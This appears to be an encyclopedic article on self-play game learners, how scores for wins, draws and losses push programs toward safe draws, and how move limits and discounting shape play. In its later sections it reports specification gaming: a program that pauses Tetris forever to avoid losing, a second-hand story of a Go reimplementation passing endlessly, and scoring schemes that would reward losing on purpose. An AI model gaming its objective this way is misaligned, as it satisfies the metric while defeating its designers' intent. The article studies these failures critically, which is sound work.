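# How early self-play learners came to avoid losing instead of winning

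## Self-play, drawn games and the reports of learners that only avoid losing

Self-play trains a game-playing program against an identical copy or an earlier version of itself. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used it for checkers in the 1950s. The method needs no human teacher, and in principle the opponent is always the right strength, because it improves as the player does.

Researchers who tried self-play on other games often ran into trouble. Sometimes a program stops losing to its copy without learning how to win, so its training becomes a long run of draws. These draws are hard to interpret because they can occur between masters who make no mistakes or between beginners who attempt nothing.

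### How a self-play learner works

Most of the early programs ran the same loop. The program chooses its moves with an evaluation function, a formula or network that scores how good a position is. It plays a game to the end, adjusts the evaluation function based on the result, and starts again. The result usually counts as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These numbers fit a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

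Suppose that in a game of noughts and crosses, crosses holds both top corners, noughts holds the centre, and noughts is to move. A program that looks one ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player) compares the six positions it can reach and may rate several of them highly. A program that looks two plies ahead finds that crosses can win on the next move unless noughts takes the top middle square.

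Minimax search generalizes this reasoning. The program builds a tree of moves and replies to some depth and scores the final positions. It then passes the scores back up the tree, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. In the example, the five careless moves score −1. The block scores 0 if the search reaches the end of the game, since neither side can force a win from there.

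A computer can search noughts and crosses to the end, but not checkers. In 1959 Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that usually looked three moves ahead in the opening, and further when captures were pending. He wrote that ideally one would ask only "Is the machine still in the game?", a wording he credited to the computer scientist John McCarthy. His program could not search that far, so he used the ratio of pieces on the two sides instead. A measurable quantity used in place of the result the designer wants is called a proxy. Samuel set the sign of the piece term by hand, and noted that with the sign reversed the program would play give-away checkers and learn to get better at giving pieces away.

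McCarthy's question is about survival. In checkers, a player who cannot move loses, so if one side must eventually run out of moves, the side that survives wins. In a game that can also end in a draw, both sides can survive without winning.

The adjustment step often takes the form of temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for one position towards the estimate for a later one. If the program rates a position at +0.4 and rates the position after the next pair of moves at 0, it lowers the earlier figure. Only the final position takes its value from the actual result, and that value works its way back over many games. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, a paper on a chess program of that name, define the temporal difference at each step as

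d = V(next position) − V(current position),

where V is the evaluation. The program changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside V, by amounts that depend on these differences. It follows that a game can leave the weights exactly as they were. If the program rates every position in a game at 0 and the game ends in a draw, every d is zero and nothing changes.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses are in equilibrium because neither can do better than a draw by playing differently. Two poor players who draw every game are not in equilibrium, since a better strategy would beat either of them. Training can still settle on their strategies if the learning procedure never tries the better one.

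### The main programs

Samuel's checkers player of 1959 learned partly by playing itself, and human opponents came to describe it as better than average. Donald Michie's MENACE (1961) learned noughts and crosses using 287 matchboxes, one for each distinct position the opening player could face, and coloured beads for the moves. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon followed in 1992 and, according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, won 19 games and lost 19 at a World Cup of Backgammon event that year. It had started from random play. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro (1994) judged that a later version with added hand-made features played at a level very close to that of the best human players.

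Michael Gherrity's SAL (1993) was the first chess program to use temporal-difference learning, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Michael Gherrity*. Two more chess learners followed, Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess in 1995 and KnightCap in the late 1990s. *Co-evolving checkers-playing programs using only win, lose, or draw* (Chellapilla and Fogel, 1999) describes neural networks that evolved by playing checkers only against one another.

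*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) reports that MENACE's matchboxes learned from a tournament against a human, so MENACE doesn't quite belong in the lists of self-play programs where it often appears. Only a later simulation, on a Pegasus 2 computer, played both sides. In the tournament, each box the machine had used gained one bead after a draw and three after a win, and lost one after a defeat.

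### What Pollack and Blair claimed

The general criticism of self-play comes from Pollack and Blair's 1996 paper *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, which examines why Tesauro had succeeded where others had not. They wrote that self-playing learners usually end up with "eccentric and brittle strategies" that are good enough for a draw against one another but do badly against people or against programs trained in other ways.

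They cite no experiment for that sentence. Blair and Pollack repeat the complaint in another paper, *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, and name chess, Go and noughts and crosses as games where the idea met serious difficulties. They describe the symptoms in a little more detail. Sometimes the players draw with each other over and over, and sometimes they keep to one kind of game and never reach the positions in which an outsider could beat them. This paper also doesn't report how many learners failed, or how. Pollack had worked on the problem himself with populations of noughts and crosses players, so the word "usually" deserves some weight, but it is still a practitioner's impression and not a measured rate.

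The second half of their sentence treats the draws as a failure, and one measurement bears on that claim. Baxter and colleagues trained KnightCap on an internet chess server against a mixture of people and programs. In 308 games its rating rose from 1650, a middling amateur level, to 2150, about the level of a human master. They then reset the weights to the same starting point, with values for the pieces and zeros for everything else, and had the program play 600 games against itself. *TDLeaf(lambda)*, a companion paper, reports that the self-play version lost a 100-game match to the server-trained version by 89 points to 11.

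Baxter and colleagues attribute this to the lack of dice in chess. A program that always makes the same choice in the same position plays nearly the same game every time, and KnightCap's games against itself looked very unlike those of people of its strength. The paper does not report how many of the 600 training games were drawn, so the result supports the criticism that self-play learners are brittle but does not test the criticism that they settle for draws. It also mentions that Beal and Smith (1997) obtained sensible piece values from self-play within 2,000 games by adding some random moves.

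### The story of the emptied board

In the best-known version of this failure, two copies of a chess or checkers program learn by playing each other, and each loses points for losing. A captured piece can't help the opponent win, so each copy learns to capture every piece it can, regardless of what it loses in return. They trade pieces until neither has enough left to win, and from then on every game is a draw.

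The published accounts of the main early checkers and chess learners contain no first-hand report of a program learning through self-play to avoid losing rather than to win, though the story is plausible.

Samuel's checkers program is the most likely place to find a learner that only avoided losing, because it played itself and the count of pieces dominated its evaluation. But Samuel computed the piece term to favor exchanges for the side that was ahead and discourage them for the side that was behind, so two such players would seldom both try to clear the board. He did see more draws as training went on. In his self-play tests, one player, Alpha, adjusted its evaluation after every move, while the other, Beta, kept its evaluation fixed during each game. Alpha won 16 and lost 12 of the 28 games in a first series. After Samuel revised the learning procedure, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6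 of the first 28 games in a new series.

Samuel took the draws and the few losses as signs that learning had become more stable. He also warned against a strict comparison, because Beta adopted Alpha's improvements less often in the second series, partly due to a programming error. He stopped unfinished games at 70 moves and judged them on the final position, so some of the six draws may have been games still undecided at that point.

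Before Samuel split his program into Alpha and Beta, he made several "relatively unsuccessful" attempts to have it learn while playing both sides. He does not describe what went wrong. Mutual destruction is one possible cause, but there are many others, including the instabilities in the learning rule that he describes at length.

SAL's draws in chess came about differently. According to *SAL*, a web page summarising Gherrity's thesis, it played 4,200 games against a different program, GNU Chess, which was free and often used by researchers as a benchmark. SAL drew eight games and lost the rest. In the drawn game shown on the page, SAL repeatedly gave up material for little in return. It drew more because GNU Chess, with one second for each move, did not foresee a draw by repetition than because of any policy of its own.

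The report closest in substance is Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, on the program NeuroChess. Thrun set the target for the last position of a game at +1, 0 or −1, according to the result. For every earlier position, the target was 0.98 times the program's own estimate two plies later. He noticed that an evaluation function that returns 0, the value of a draw, for every position almost satisfies this rule. In a decisive game with 40 training positions, it matches the target of 0.98 × 0 = 0 for the first 39 and is wrong only for the last. A learner that reduces its average error can therefore drift towards giving every position the value of a draw. Thrun countered this by multiplying the learning rate for final positions by 20, a figure he found by experiment.

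This is a documented case of a learner pulled towards rating every position as a draw, but it concerns the program's predictions, not its style of play. A program that rates all positions equally has no reason to prefer any move, including one that wins a piece. With the correction, NeuroChess learned to protect and trade its material, and it won about 13% of its games against GNU Chess when both used the same search. The case is also weak evidence about pure self-play, because Thrun began each training game with moves from a database of grandmaster games and had the program play itself only from there.

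The story of the emptied board is therefore best treated as an illustration. It may come from a thesis or a laboratory anecdote, and its absence from the papers does not prove that it never happened. But anyone who presents it as a historical event should cite a source. Thrun's nearly constant evaluation function and KnightCap's heavy defeat by a version of itself that had played other opponents are documented, but they are weaker cases.

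### Three explanations for a run of draws

A learner that draws every game against its copy may do so because the score rewards safety. If the designer gives −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else, a draw is worth as much as a win, and any attempt to win that carries some risk of losing lowers the expected score. The usual scale of +1, 0 and −1 makes a win worth more than a draw, but it can still favor safe play. An attack that wins three times in ten and loses four times in ten has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 of a quiet draw. A learner that attacks badly therefore scores better by not attacking, and so gets little practice at it. If this explanation is right, changing the value of a draw should change how the learner plays.

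Alternatively, the score may be sound and the training process may have got stuck. Two copies that repeat one drawn game, and rate all its positions at 0, produce no differences to learn from, however much a win would be worth. Blair and Pollack describe a feedback loop that leads towards such a state. The more a player specialises in one kind of position, the more it gains by steering games there, and the more games go there, the more it gains by specialising. They call this collusion and compare it to a secret pact, though neither player needs to intend it. Pollack and Blair call the state where the loop settles a "mediocre stable state". If this explanation is right, a different opponent or starting position should restart learning without a change to the score.

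Frequent draws may also be a sign of correct play, as in noughts and crosses. In Michie's simulation, the opening player had an advantage of about two to one when both sides moved at random. When both sides learned, each reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. Expert players of noughts and crosses draw with each other, so the share of draws should grow as learners improve. Someone who saw only the self-play results could not tell such a learner from a stuck one, but games against a strong outsider would show the difference, because a learner that draws through correct play will keep drawing.

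More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they require different evidence. Poor results against outsiders, the second half of Pollack and Blair's complaint, show that a learner is not playing correctly, but not whether the cause is a bad score or stalled training. Separating those causes requires changing one while holding the other fixed. The KnightCap experiment comes close to this, since Baxter and colleagues kept the starting weights and learning method the same and changed the opponents. The large gap that resulted suggests that the training process was the cause, at least for that program, but this evidence comes from a single self-play run and one match of 100 games.

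## Setting the score for wins, draws and losses

Before training, a designer can use simple algebra to work out which behaviour earns more points, and so whether the score rewards safe play. Training may still fail to produce that behaviour.

### When a safe draw is worth more than playing on

Let w, d and l be the points for a win, a draw and a loss. Suppose a player can take a certain draw now, perhaps by repeating moves, or play on with a chance p of winning and a chance q of losing. If it plays on and neither happens, the game is a draw anyway, so the expected score of playing on is

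pw + ql + (1 − p − q)d = d + p(w − d) − q(d − l).

Playing on therefore beats the certain draw only if

p(w − d) > q(d − l).

The left side is the expected gain in score from games that turn into wins, and the right side is the expected drop in score from games that turn into losses. The player therefore needs more than (d − l)/(w − d) wins for every loss. Between equal players, p = q, so playing on raises the expected score only if a draw is worth less than the average of a win and a loss, or d < (w + l)/2.

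On the usual scale of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the average of a win and a loss is 0, the same as a draw, so equal players have no reason to prefer either a draw or playing on. If a loss scores −2 instead of −1, the average falls to −0.5 and the draw is better. Football leagues give 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, which makes the average 1.5 and favors playing on. MENACE, the matchbox machine, used bead rewards of +3, +1 and −1. Although a draw earned a bead, it was no better than playing on for equal players, because the average of 3 and −1 is also 1.

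Adding the same amount to all three numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the inequality. MENACE's rewards, for example, are the usual scale doubled and then raised by one. A designer can therefore rescale any scheme so that a win is +1 and a loss is −1, which makes the relative value of a draw clear. On that scale, a draw is worth +1/3 under the +1/0/−2 scheme and −1/3 under the football scheme.

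When a program plays a copy of itself, one side may still have an advantage. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, reports that when both sides play noughts and crosses at random, the first player wins 59% of games, draws 13% and loses 28%. The second player's expected score on the usual scale is therefore 0.28 − 0.59 = −0.31, so a guaranteed draw would be an improvement even against an exact copy. Other games are more even. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, which trained on the board game Stratego by self-play with the usual scale, and the two sides earned roughly equal returns.

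### The piece-trading case

The following percentages are invented for illustration. Two equally strong checkers programs reach a position with most of their pieces still on the board. If one plays on, it wins 35% of the time, loses 35% and draws 30%. If it trades pieces whenever it can, too few remain for either side to force a win easily, and it wins 5%, loses 5% and draws 90%.

Under +1/0/−2, playing on is worth 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35 and trading is worth 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. Trading scores better, although the program wins only a seventh as often. If a draw instead scores −0.5 and a loss −1, playing on is worth 0.35 − 0.35 − 0.15 = −0.15 and trading is worth 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.45 = −0.45, so the program does better to play on.

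| Win / draw / loss | Value of a draw if win = +1 and loss = −1 | Wins needed per loss | Playing on | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 / 0 / −2 | +1/3 | 2 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| 3 / 1 / 0 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| +3 / +1 / −1 (MENACE) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 / −0.5 / −1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Trading cuts the chances of winning and losing by the same factor, so it moves the expected score towards the value of a draw. This helps a program whose expected score is below that value and hurts one whose expected score is above it.

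For the same reason, the usual scale doesn't stop a weaker player from trading. A program might win 21% of its games and lose 42% if it plays on, but win 3% and lose 6% if it trades. With scores of +1/0/−1, playing on is worth −0.21 and trading is worth −0.03, so the program does better by trading. If a draw scores −0.5 instead of 0, playing on is worth −0.395 and trading −0.485, so playing on is better. These figures don't include a reward for captured pieces, which would give the program a separate reason to trade.

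### MENACE and the value of a draw

MENACE always moved first. On each turn its operator found the box whose label matched the position on the board, treating rotations and reflections as the same position. He shook the box and tilted it forward so that a V-shaped partition at the front caught one bead. The bead's colour determined which square to play. He left the box open and, after the human opponent replied, went to the next box.

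At the end of the game, Michie either added beads of the chosen colour to every open box or took the chosen bead away, depending on the result. He considered a draw against a human good and a win exceptional.

The opening box started with four beads of each colour, and the boxes for the machine's second, third and fourth moves started with three, two and one of each. A single bead therefore made more difference late in the game, when a move was more likely to have decided the result. Because of symmetry, the opening box needed only three colours, for a corner, an edge and the centre, so it held 12 beads. If the machine opened in a corner, the chance that it would do so again rose from 33% to 47% after a win and to 38% after a draw, and fell to 27% after a defeat. In a late box with one bead of each of three colours, a draw raised the chance of the same move from 33% to 50%, while a defeat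 removed the move for good.

This gave the machine a bias towards safety that the average reward does not show. For example, a late move that always draws and one that wins half the time and loses half the time both gain an average of one bead per try. But if the risky move has only one bead, it has a 50% chance of disappearing the first time the machine tries it, while the safe move can only become more likely.

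Martin Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine*, describes a 220-game match between MENACE and Michie, played over two days. Michie won easily at first. The machine soon abandoned every opening except the corner, and after the 20th game it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound variations, hoping to trap it. These worked until the machine learned to deal with them, and Michie stopped after losing eight games out of ten.

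The machine could do no better than draw against sound moves, so this run of draws did not mean that it had stopped learning. Once Michie played unsound moves, the machine had a chance to win, and by Gardner's account it learned to do so.

Brooks is sceptical of the results Michie reported for MENACE, because his own simulation of the machine did much worse. He suspects that Michie chose his training games carefully and then played rather randomly. Brooks also changed the simulated machine's opponent while keeping the bead rewards the same. Against a perfect player, the machine usually learned to draw every game within about 200 games. After 4,000 games of this training, Brooks tested it against a player that made a random move a quarter of the time. It won 38% of those games, drew 48% and lost 14%. A machine trained against this fallible player won 56% of its games against it, drew 42% and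 lost 2%, and still drew 99% of its games against the perfect player.

The reward for a draw was one bead in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Brooks attributes the difference to the first machine's training, in which it never won a game and so never learned any winning moves.

Michie changed the scoring in his later computer version. He thought it obvious that a draw should count as a success for a player that usually loses and as a failure for one that usually wins. The modified program therefore scored results as +1, 0 and −1 and subtracted a running average of past results. If that average was −0.5, a draw counted as +0.5, and if it was +0.5, a draw counted as −0.5. Because the program subtracted the same amount from every result, the change affected how quickly it learned but not which result was worth a risk. It also doesn't help the program escape a long run of draws,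 because the average settles at 0 and further draws then change nothing.

Gardner's column also describes a machine that learned only from its defeats. He designed a small game called hexapawn, with three pawns a side on a three-by-three board, and a robot made of 24 matchboxes to play it. When the robot lost, its owner removed the bead for its last move. When it won, the owner put all the beads back and added none. In the 50-game run that Gardner shows, the robot lost 11 of the first 36 games and played perfectly after that. Hexapawn cannot end in a draw, so a player that never loses always wins. In a game with draws, the same rule would not distinguish a draw from a win.

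### Evolved checkers players with a double penalty for losing

Chellapilla and Fogel used the +1/0/−2 scheme in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* to score a population of 15 neural networks that evaluated checkers positions. In each generation, every network produced a randomly altered copy of itself. Each of the 30 networks then played five games as red against randomly chosen opponents, so each played about ten games overall. A game that reached 100 moves counted as a draw. The 15 networks with the most points survived into the next generation. Chellapilla and Fogel chose the scoring values as "reasonable" and did not claim they were the best.

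A network that drew all ten of its games scored 0. It ranked above one that won six and lost four, which scored 6 − 8 = −2, but below one that won seven and lost three, which scored 7 − 6 = 1. Among networks of nearly equal strength, this scoring should favor the ones that draw. The effect matters less when strength varies widely, because the best networks can then win far more than two games for each one they lose.

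The evolution ran for 840 generations over six months. Chellapilla and Fogel then entered the best network's moves in 165 games against people on a gaming website. The network won 94 games, drew 32 and lost 39. Its rating of about 2046 put it in the expert class and above 99.61% of the site's registered players.

The program won more than half its games and lost more often than it drew, so it was not playing for draws. Against opponents rated below 2000 it won 84, drew 20 and lost 11, and against stronger ones it won 10, drew 12 and lost 28. Under its training score, a draw would have been worth most against the stronger opponents, but the program still lost more than half of those games.

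The results of two control matches are less clear. In the first, the network played 14 games against a program that only counted pieces, with both sides searching eight ply ahead. The network won two games. In the other 12, the players moved back and forth indefinitely, although the network had more material in 10 of them. Chellapilla and Fogel used a stronger program, Blitz98, to play out these games, which gave the network eight more wins, one loss and three draws. In the second match, both sides had two minutes to search for each move, and again the players themselves finished only two of the 14 games.

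So the network could get ahead and then fail to finish, as one might expect of a learner that could score well just by not losing. But the piece-counting program had never trained under any score, and the repetition required its moves as much as the network's. An eight-ply search may also be too short to find a win, which a designer can address separately, for instance by rewarding faster wins.

The paper gives no draw rates for the training games and no comparison with a loss scored at −1. Evolution still produced an expert player under the heavier penalty of −2, and there is no good evidence that the penalty made draws more common. Testing this would require running the same evolution with each penalty and counting the draws in each generation.

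### Taking points away for a draw

The most direct remedy for a score that favors draws is to penalize draws. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) did this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* with simulated wrestlers, some four-legged and some humanlike. A wrestler won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received +1000 and the loser −1000, and if neither won, both received −1000. The researchers scored a race between two runners the same way, giving both −1000 if neither reached its goal.

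When a draw scores the same as a loss, the right side of the inequality is zero, and any chance of winning justifies playing on. *CompetEvo* (2024), which trained wrestlers whose bodies could change along with their tactics, kept the −1000 for a draw "to encourage confrontation", because the agents might not learn aggressive behaviour without it. That is a sensible reason for the design, but not a measurement of the penalty's effect. Bansal and colleagues' agents did learn to tackle, duck and block across the various contests, but their training also included rewards for basic movement early on and opponents picked from older versions, so these skills can't be credited to the penalty alone.

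*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) used a milder version, in which a wrestler received +2000 for a win, −2000 for a loss and −1000 for a draw. Dividing these scores by 2000 gives the +1/−0.5/−1 scheme from the piece-trading example. Playing on is better than accepting a draw if the wrestler wins more than one game for every three it loses, but a wrestler that is likely to lose still gains by holding out for a draw.

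Under the harsher scheme, holding out for a draw gains nothing over losing. An attack that wins once in a hundred games and loses the rest scores 10 − 990 = −980 in total, which is better than the −1000 from a hundred draws. A learner trained this way gets no reward for learning to defend a lost position, and it will take risks that lose it points in any competition where a draw counts for more than a loss. The scheme also penalises correct play in games that should end in a draw.

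A draw penalty also means that the game is no longer zero-sum. With the wrestlers' scoring, the two sides' scores add up to 0 in a decisive game and −2000 in a draw, so two copies of a program do better in total when one of them wins. If a designer trains one network on the average score of both sides, losing on purpose becomes as good as winning. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models by self-play on text games and treats each side as a separate learner, with its opponent's moves held fixed, because the average over both sides of a zero-sum game is always zero. With a draw penalty the average would vary, but it would reward any decisive game, however badly the loser played.

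A penalty can also change who wins. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) tests a rule under which White loses if it completes a repetition of the position. The chess engine Stockfish played itself from 100 common openings, with and without the rule. Under the rule, draws fell and Black's share of wins rose by much more than White's, as intended. The same happened when the engine's settings made White avoid draws and Black accept them. Stockfish does not learn from these games, so the result shows how the penalty affects play, not how it affects training.

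If the penalty covers only some draws, a player may look for the others. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), language models write successive versions of a chess engine, which then plays Stockfish. A game that reaches 300 ply scores 0, the same as a loss. After one such game, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rewrote its engine to value a draw more highly as the limit approached, from 0.6 of a pawn at ply 170 to nine pawns at ply 280. The engine then steered towards an ordinary draw to avoid reaching the limit. In a later game, it used these values from ply 227 until Stockfish made a mistake, and then won by checkmate.

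Another model, Claude Opus 5, made its engine treat a draw as worth 1.2 pawns whenever the engine was at least 2.5 pawns behind. This follows from the inequality when a player is much more likely to lose than to win. Neither case involves self-play, but both show that preferring a draw can be good judgment in a bad position.

Some designers do not change the score. Li and colleagues gave 0 for a draw and trained four language models on three fixed games. The share of draws rose from 7–13% early in training to 25–31% at the end. With training on a collection of 336 game variants, the share ended at 5–15%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower share to the variety of games. But they had also excluded games with too few decisive results, and a model that plays each game only a few times has less chance to learn how to draw it, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

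Li and colleagues also point out that a draw can change a model's weights without teaching it anything. If every available move leads to the same result, the changes cancel out on average, whatever number the designer subtracts from the score. A draw penalty also teaches the learner nothing if every line of play it tries ends in a draw, because the penalty then falls equally on every move.

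## Making the program finish the game

The points for a win, a draw and a loss affect training only when a game reaches a result. A program may get into a winning position and then move aimlessly, or it may find a way to keep a lost game from ending.

### Samuel's sense of direction

Samuel illustrated the wandering with a checkers ending of two kings against one. His program stored positions from earlier games with their scores, a method he called rote learning. The side with two kings can win from nearly every such position, so the program would eventually store nearly all of them as wins. When it looked ahead from one of them, every move would lead to another stored win. Perhaps only one of those moves would be on the direct path to victory, but the scores would not distinguish it from the others. The program could therefore move a king back and forth indefinitely in a winning position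 without finishing the game.

Samuel's remedy was to give the program what he called a sense of direction. Each time the program passed a score back up the tree by one ply, it made the score slightly smaller in magnitude, which led it to favor faster wins when it was ahead and slower losses when it was behind. Suppose a win is worth 100 points, a loss is worth −100, and each ply reduces the magnitude by one. A win 3 ply away then scores 97 and a win 9 ply away scores 91, so the program chooses the faster win. A loss 3 ply away scores −97 and a loss 9 ply away scores −91, so the program chooses the slower loss.

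Wasted moves now lower the score. If the program shuffles a king, the opponent replies, and the win is still 3 ply away, the shuffle scores 95, compared with 97 for the direct move.

The memory of old positions makes this more useful. If the program searches 3 ply ahead and meets a stored position whose score came from an earlier 3-ply search, the resulting score is as good as one from a 6-ply search. The program can store that score too, so over many games the scores come to reflect wins too far ahead for a single search to find.

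Subtracting a little from the score per ply helps less in a program without such a memory. If the program searches exactly eight ply ahead and finds no win, the subtraction lowers every score at the bottom of the tree by the same eight steps, so the ranking of the moves doesn't change. It would therefore probably not have prevented the aimless moves in Chellapilla and Fogel's eight-ply control match.

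Samuel wrote that several of his early attempts at learning failed because they did not take proper account of direction, which he said was very important even for a program that did no learning. Of the early reports, Samuel's comes closest to describing a learner that could get ahead but not win, which is a different failure from the emptied board. He does not describe the failed attempts further, so they may have ended in draws, run on until he stopped them, or gone wrong in some other way.

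With the shrinking scores, the rote-learning program learned to play a very good opening and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance. Its play in the middle of the game hardly improved, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He reports no run with the same memory but without the shrinking scores, so it is unclear how much they improved its endings.

### Discounting and time costs

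Modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards that follow its actions, usually gets the same effect from a discount factor. This is a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward r that arrives after t moves counts as

γᵗ × r.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a win worth 1 point counts as 0.97 if it is 3 moves away and 0.91 if it is 9 moves away. Thrun's NeuroChess discounted in the same way, with a factor of 0.98. In a won game with 40 training positions, a perfectly consistent evaluation would rate the first position at 0.98³⁹, or about 0.45.

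Multiplying has one advantage over subtracting a fixed amount, which is that a discounted win gets smaller but stays above zero. At γ = 0.99, a win 200 moves away still counts as 0.13. With subtraction, in the example with 100 points, a win 100 ply away is worth nothing and looks like a draw.

Neither method helps in a drawn position. If a draw scores 0, its timing doesn't change the score, and the program gains nothing by leaving a position where every move it considers leads to a draw. If the designer scores a draw below 0, discounting makes a late draw better than an early one, so the program gains by delaying it.

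Discounting also changes which risks are worth taking. At γ = 0.99, a certain win 100 moves away is worth 0.37. An attack that decides the game within five moves, winning 70% of the time and losing 30%, is worth about 0.95 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.38. The program would choose the attack and lose three in ten games it could have won for certain. A factor closer to 1 reduces this problem but also reduces the difference in value between a direct win and a slow one.

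A designer can instead subtract a fixed penalty for every move, but this can make a quick loss score higher than a long draw. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, a draw after 200 moves scores −2, while an immediate loss scores −1. Even a win on move 200 scores only 1 − 2 = −1, the same as an immediate loss.

To keep every win above every draw, and every draw above every loss, the total move penalty in the longest possible game must be smaller than the gap between a win and a draw or between a draw and a loss. On the usual scale of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, that gap is 1, so in games of up to 200 moves the penalty must be less than 0.005 per move. A penalty below this limit can still encourage reckless play. At 0.004 per move, a 200-move draw scores −0.8, so a program would do just as well to gamble immediately on a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of losing.

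A penalty for every move has another drawback in self-play: it falls on both players, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Samuel's shrinking scores avoid this, because a win worth 97 to one side is worth −97 to the other. If each player loses 0.01 points per move, two copies that draw after 200 moves have a combined score of −4, while if one resigns at once the combined score is 0. Training one network on the combined score would therefore reward resigning, as it would with a penalty for draws.

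### Programs that put off the result for ever

It makes sense for a losing player to delay, since the opponent may make a mistake. But a program that can delay forever without penalty never has to lose. With a discount factor below 1, a loss postponed forever is worth 0, the same as a draw.

The best-documented program to do something like this paused Tetris when it was about to lose. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes its general method for playing games on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a humorous conference, but Murphy says the work is real.

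Murphy first recorded himself briefly playing a game. A program called learnfun searched the recording for places in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where the numbers tended to rise, as a score or a level number does. It combined these into measures of progress. A second program, playfun, tried button presses on an emulator, software that imitates the console and can return to any saved moment. Playfun kept 40 candidate sequences of future presses and repeatedly chose the next ten frames of presses, about a sixth of a second of play, that seemed likely to raise the measures most.

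Playfun played Tetris very badly. It stacked the pieces carelessly, perhaps because placing a piece immediately earns a few points, and it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and did not resume.

Playfun did not use self-play. Tetris has one player, and the program took its measures of progress from a recording of a human. During a run, Playfun changed how often it tried particular button sequences, but it chose its moves mainly by searching ahead and did not improve over repeated games.

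Describing playfun as trying not to lose is also a little misleading, because its measures contained no separate penalty for losing. Murphy explains a similar pause in Bubble Bobble by the fact that a few numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising while the game is paused, so pausing probably counts as modest progress. He does not repeat this explanation for Tetris, but the same conditions held there. His recording included the start button, which also pauses the game, because he had needed it to get through the menus, and the measures included counters that rose with every frame.

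Pausing helped playfun in Bubble Bobble. With one life left, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, and kept trying new button sequences. When it found a promising one, it resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. In Tetris, the stack had grown so high that there was probably no good sequence to find.

Earlier in the project, the weight on pressing no buttons sometimes grew until every candidate sequence consisted of waiting, so Murphy limited how much weight any short sequence could gain or lose and kept some of the candidates completely random. He was reluctant to ban the start button outright, and suggested letting the search skip a turn instead, so it could look for better options without pausing the game.

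Samuel's sense of direction would not have stopped the Tetris program from pausing, because it makes a losing program delay. A penalty for elapsed time could have stopped it if the penalty also applied during pauses, and so could a rule that counted a long pause as a loss.

A more doubtful story concerns the board game Go. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of programs that met their stated objectives in unintended ways, includes a reimplementation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to the entry, the new program learned to pass forever if passing was an allowed move. An anonymous contributor submitted the entry, which cites a talk by the programmer Xuanyi Chew.

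*A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go* (Chew, 2018) describes a version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, written in the programming language Go. The program played itself to produce training games, trained its network on them, matched the new network against the old one, and repeated the process.

But neither the transcript of Chew's slides nor the code's documentation, Gorgonia's *agogo* (2018), mentions endless passing. The documentation includes a setting called "DontPreferPass", which shows that the programmers had thought about how readily the search should pass. However, it appears in sample settings for noughts and crosses and is not evidence that a Go player ever passed endlessly. Chew may have told the story aloud in the talk, but without his own account, the claim remains second-hand.

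The rules of Go also make the story hard to take literally. A game ends when the players pass consecutively or when one resigns (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*), so two players who pass on an empty board finish the game immediately. White normally receives extra points for moving second and would win that game, so Black has a reason to play a stone instead.

If the passing went on forever within a single game, the program must have lacked the rule that ends the game, and it would have had no results to learn from. But "forever" may instead describe a long series of games that both sides ended by passing. In that case Black kept losing and should have learned to play on, provided that its training ever tried another move. Tian and colleagues' program, also a reimplementation of AlphaZero, allowed passes and reached superhuman strength, so allowing passes is not enough to cause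 the behaviour.

### Ways to end an unfinished game

Most self-play training needs a rule for stopping long games, because computer time is limited and two weak players can play on indefinitely. Each rule rewards different behaviour from the side that is ahead and the side that is behind.

| Rule for an unfinished game | Effect on the player who is behind | Effect on the player who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
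| Score it as a draw at a move limit | Gains a draw by delaying | Must win before the limit |
| Score it as a loss for both at a move limit | Gains nothing by delaying | Must win, or settle for an ordinary draw, before the limit |
| Call a repeated position a draw | Gains a draw by forcing repetition | Must avoid repetition |
| Forbid a repeated position | Must find new ways to delay | Must find new moves too |
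| Judge who is ahead at a move limit | Gains nothing by delaying | Gains a win without finishing |
| Discard the game | Escapes the loss by delaying | Gets no credit for the lead |

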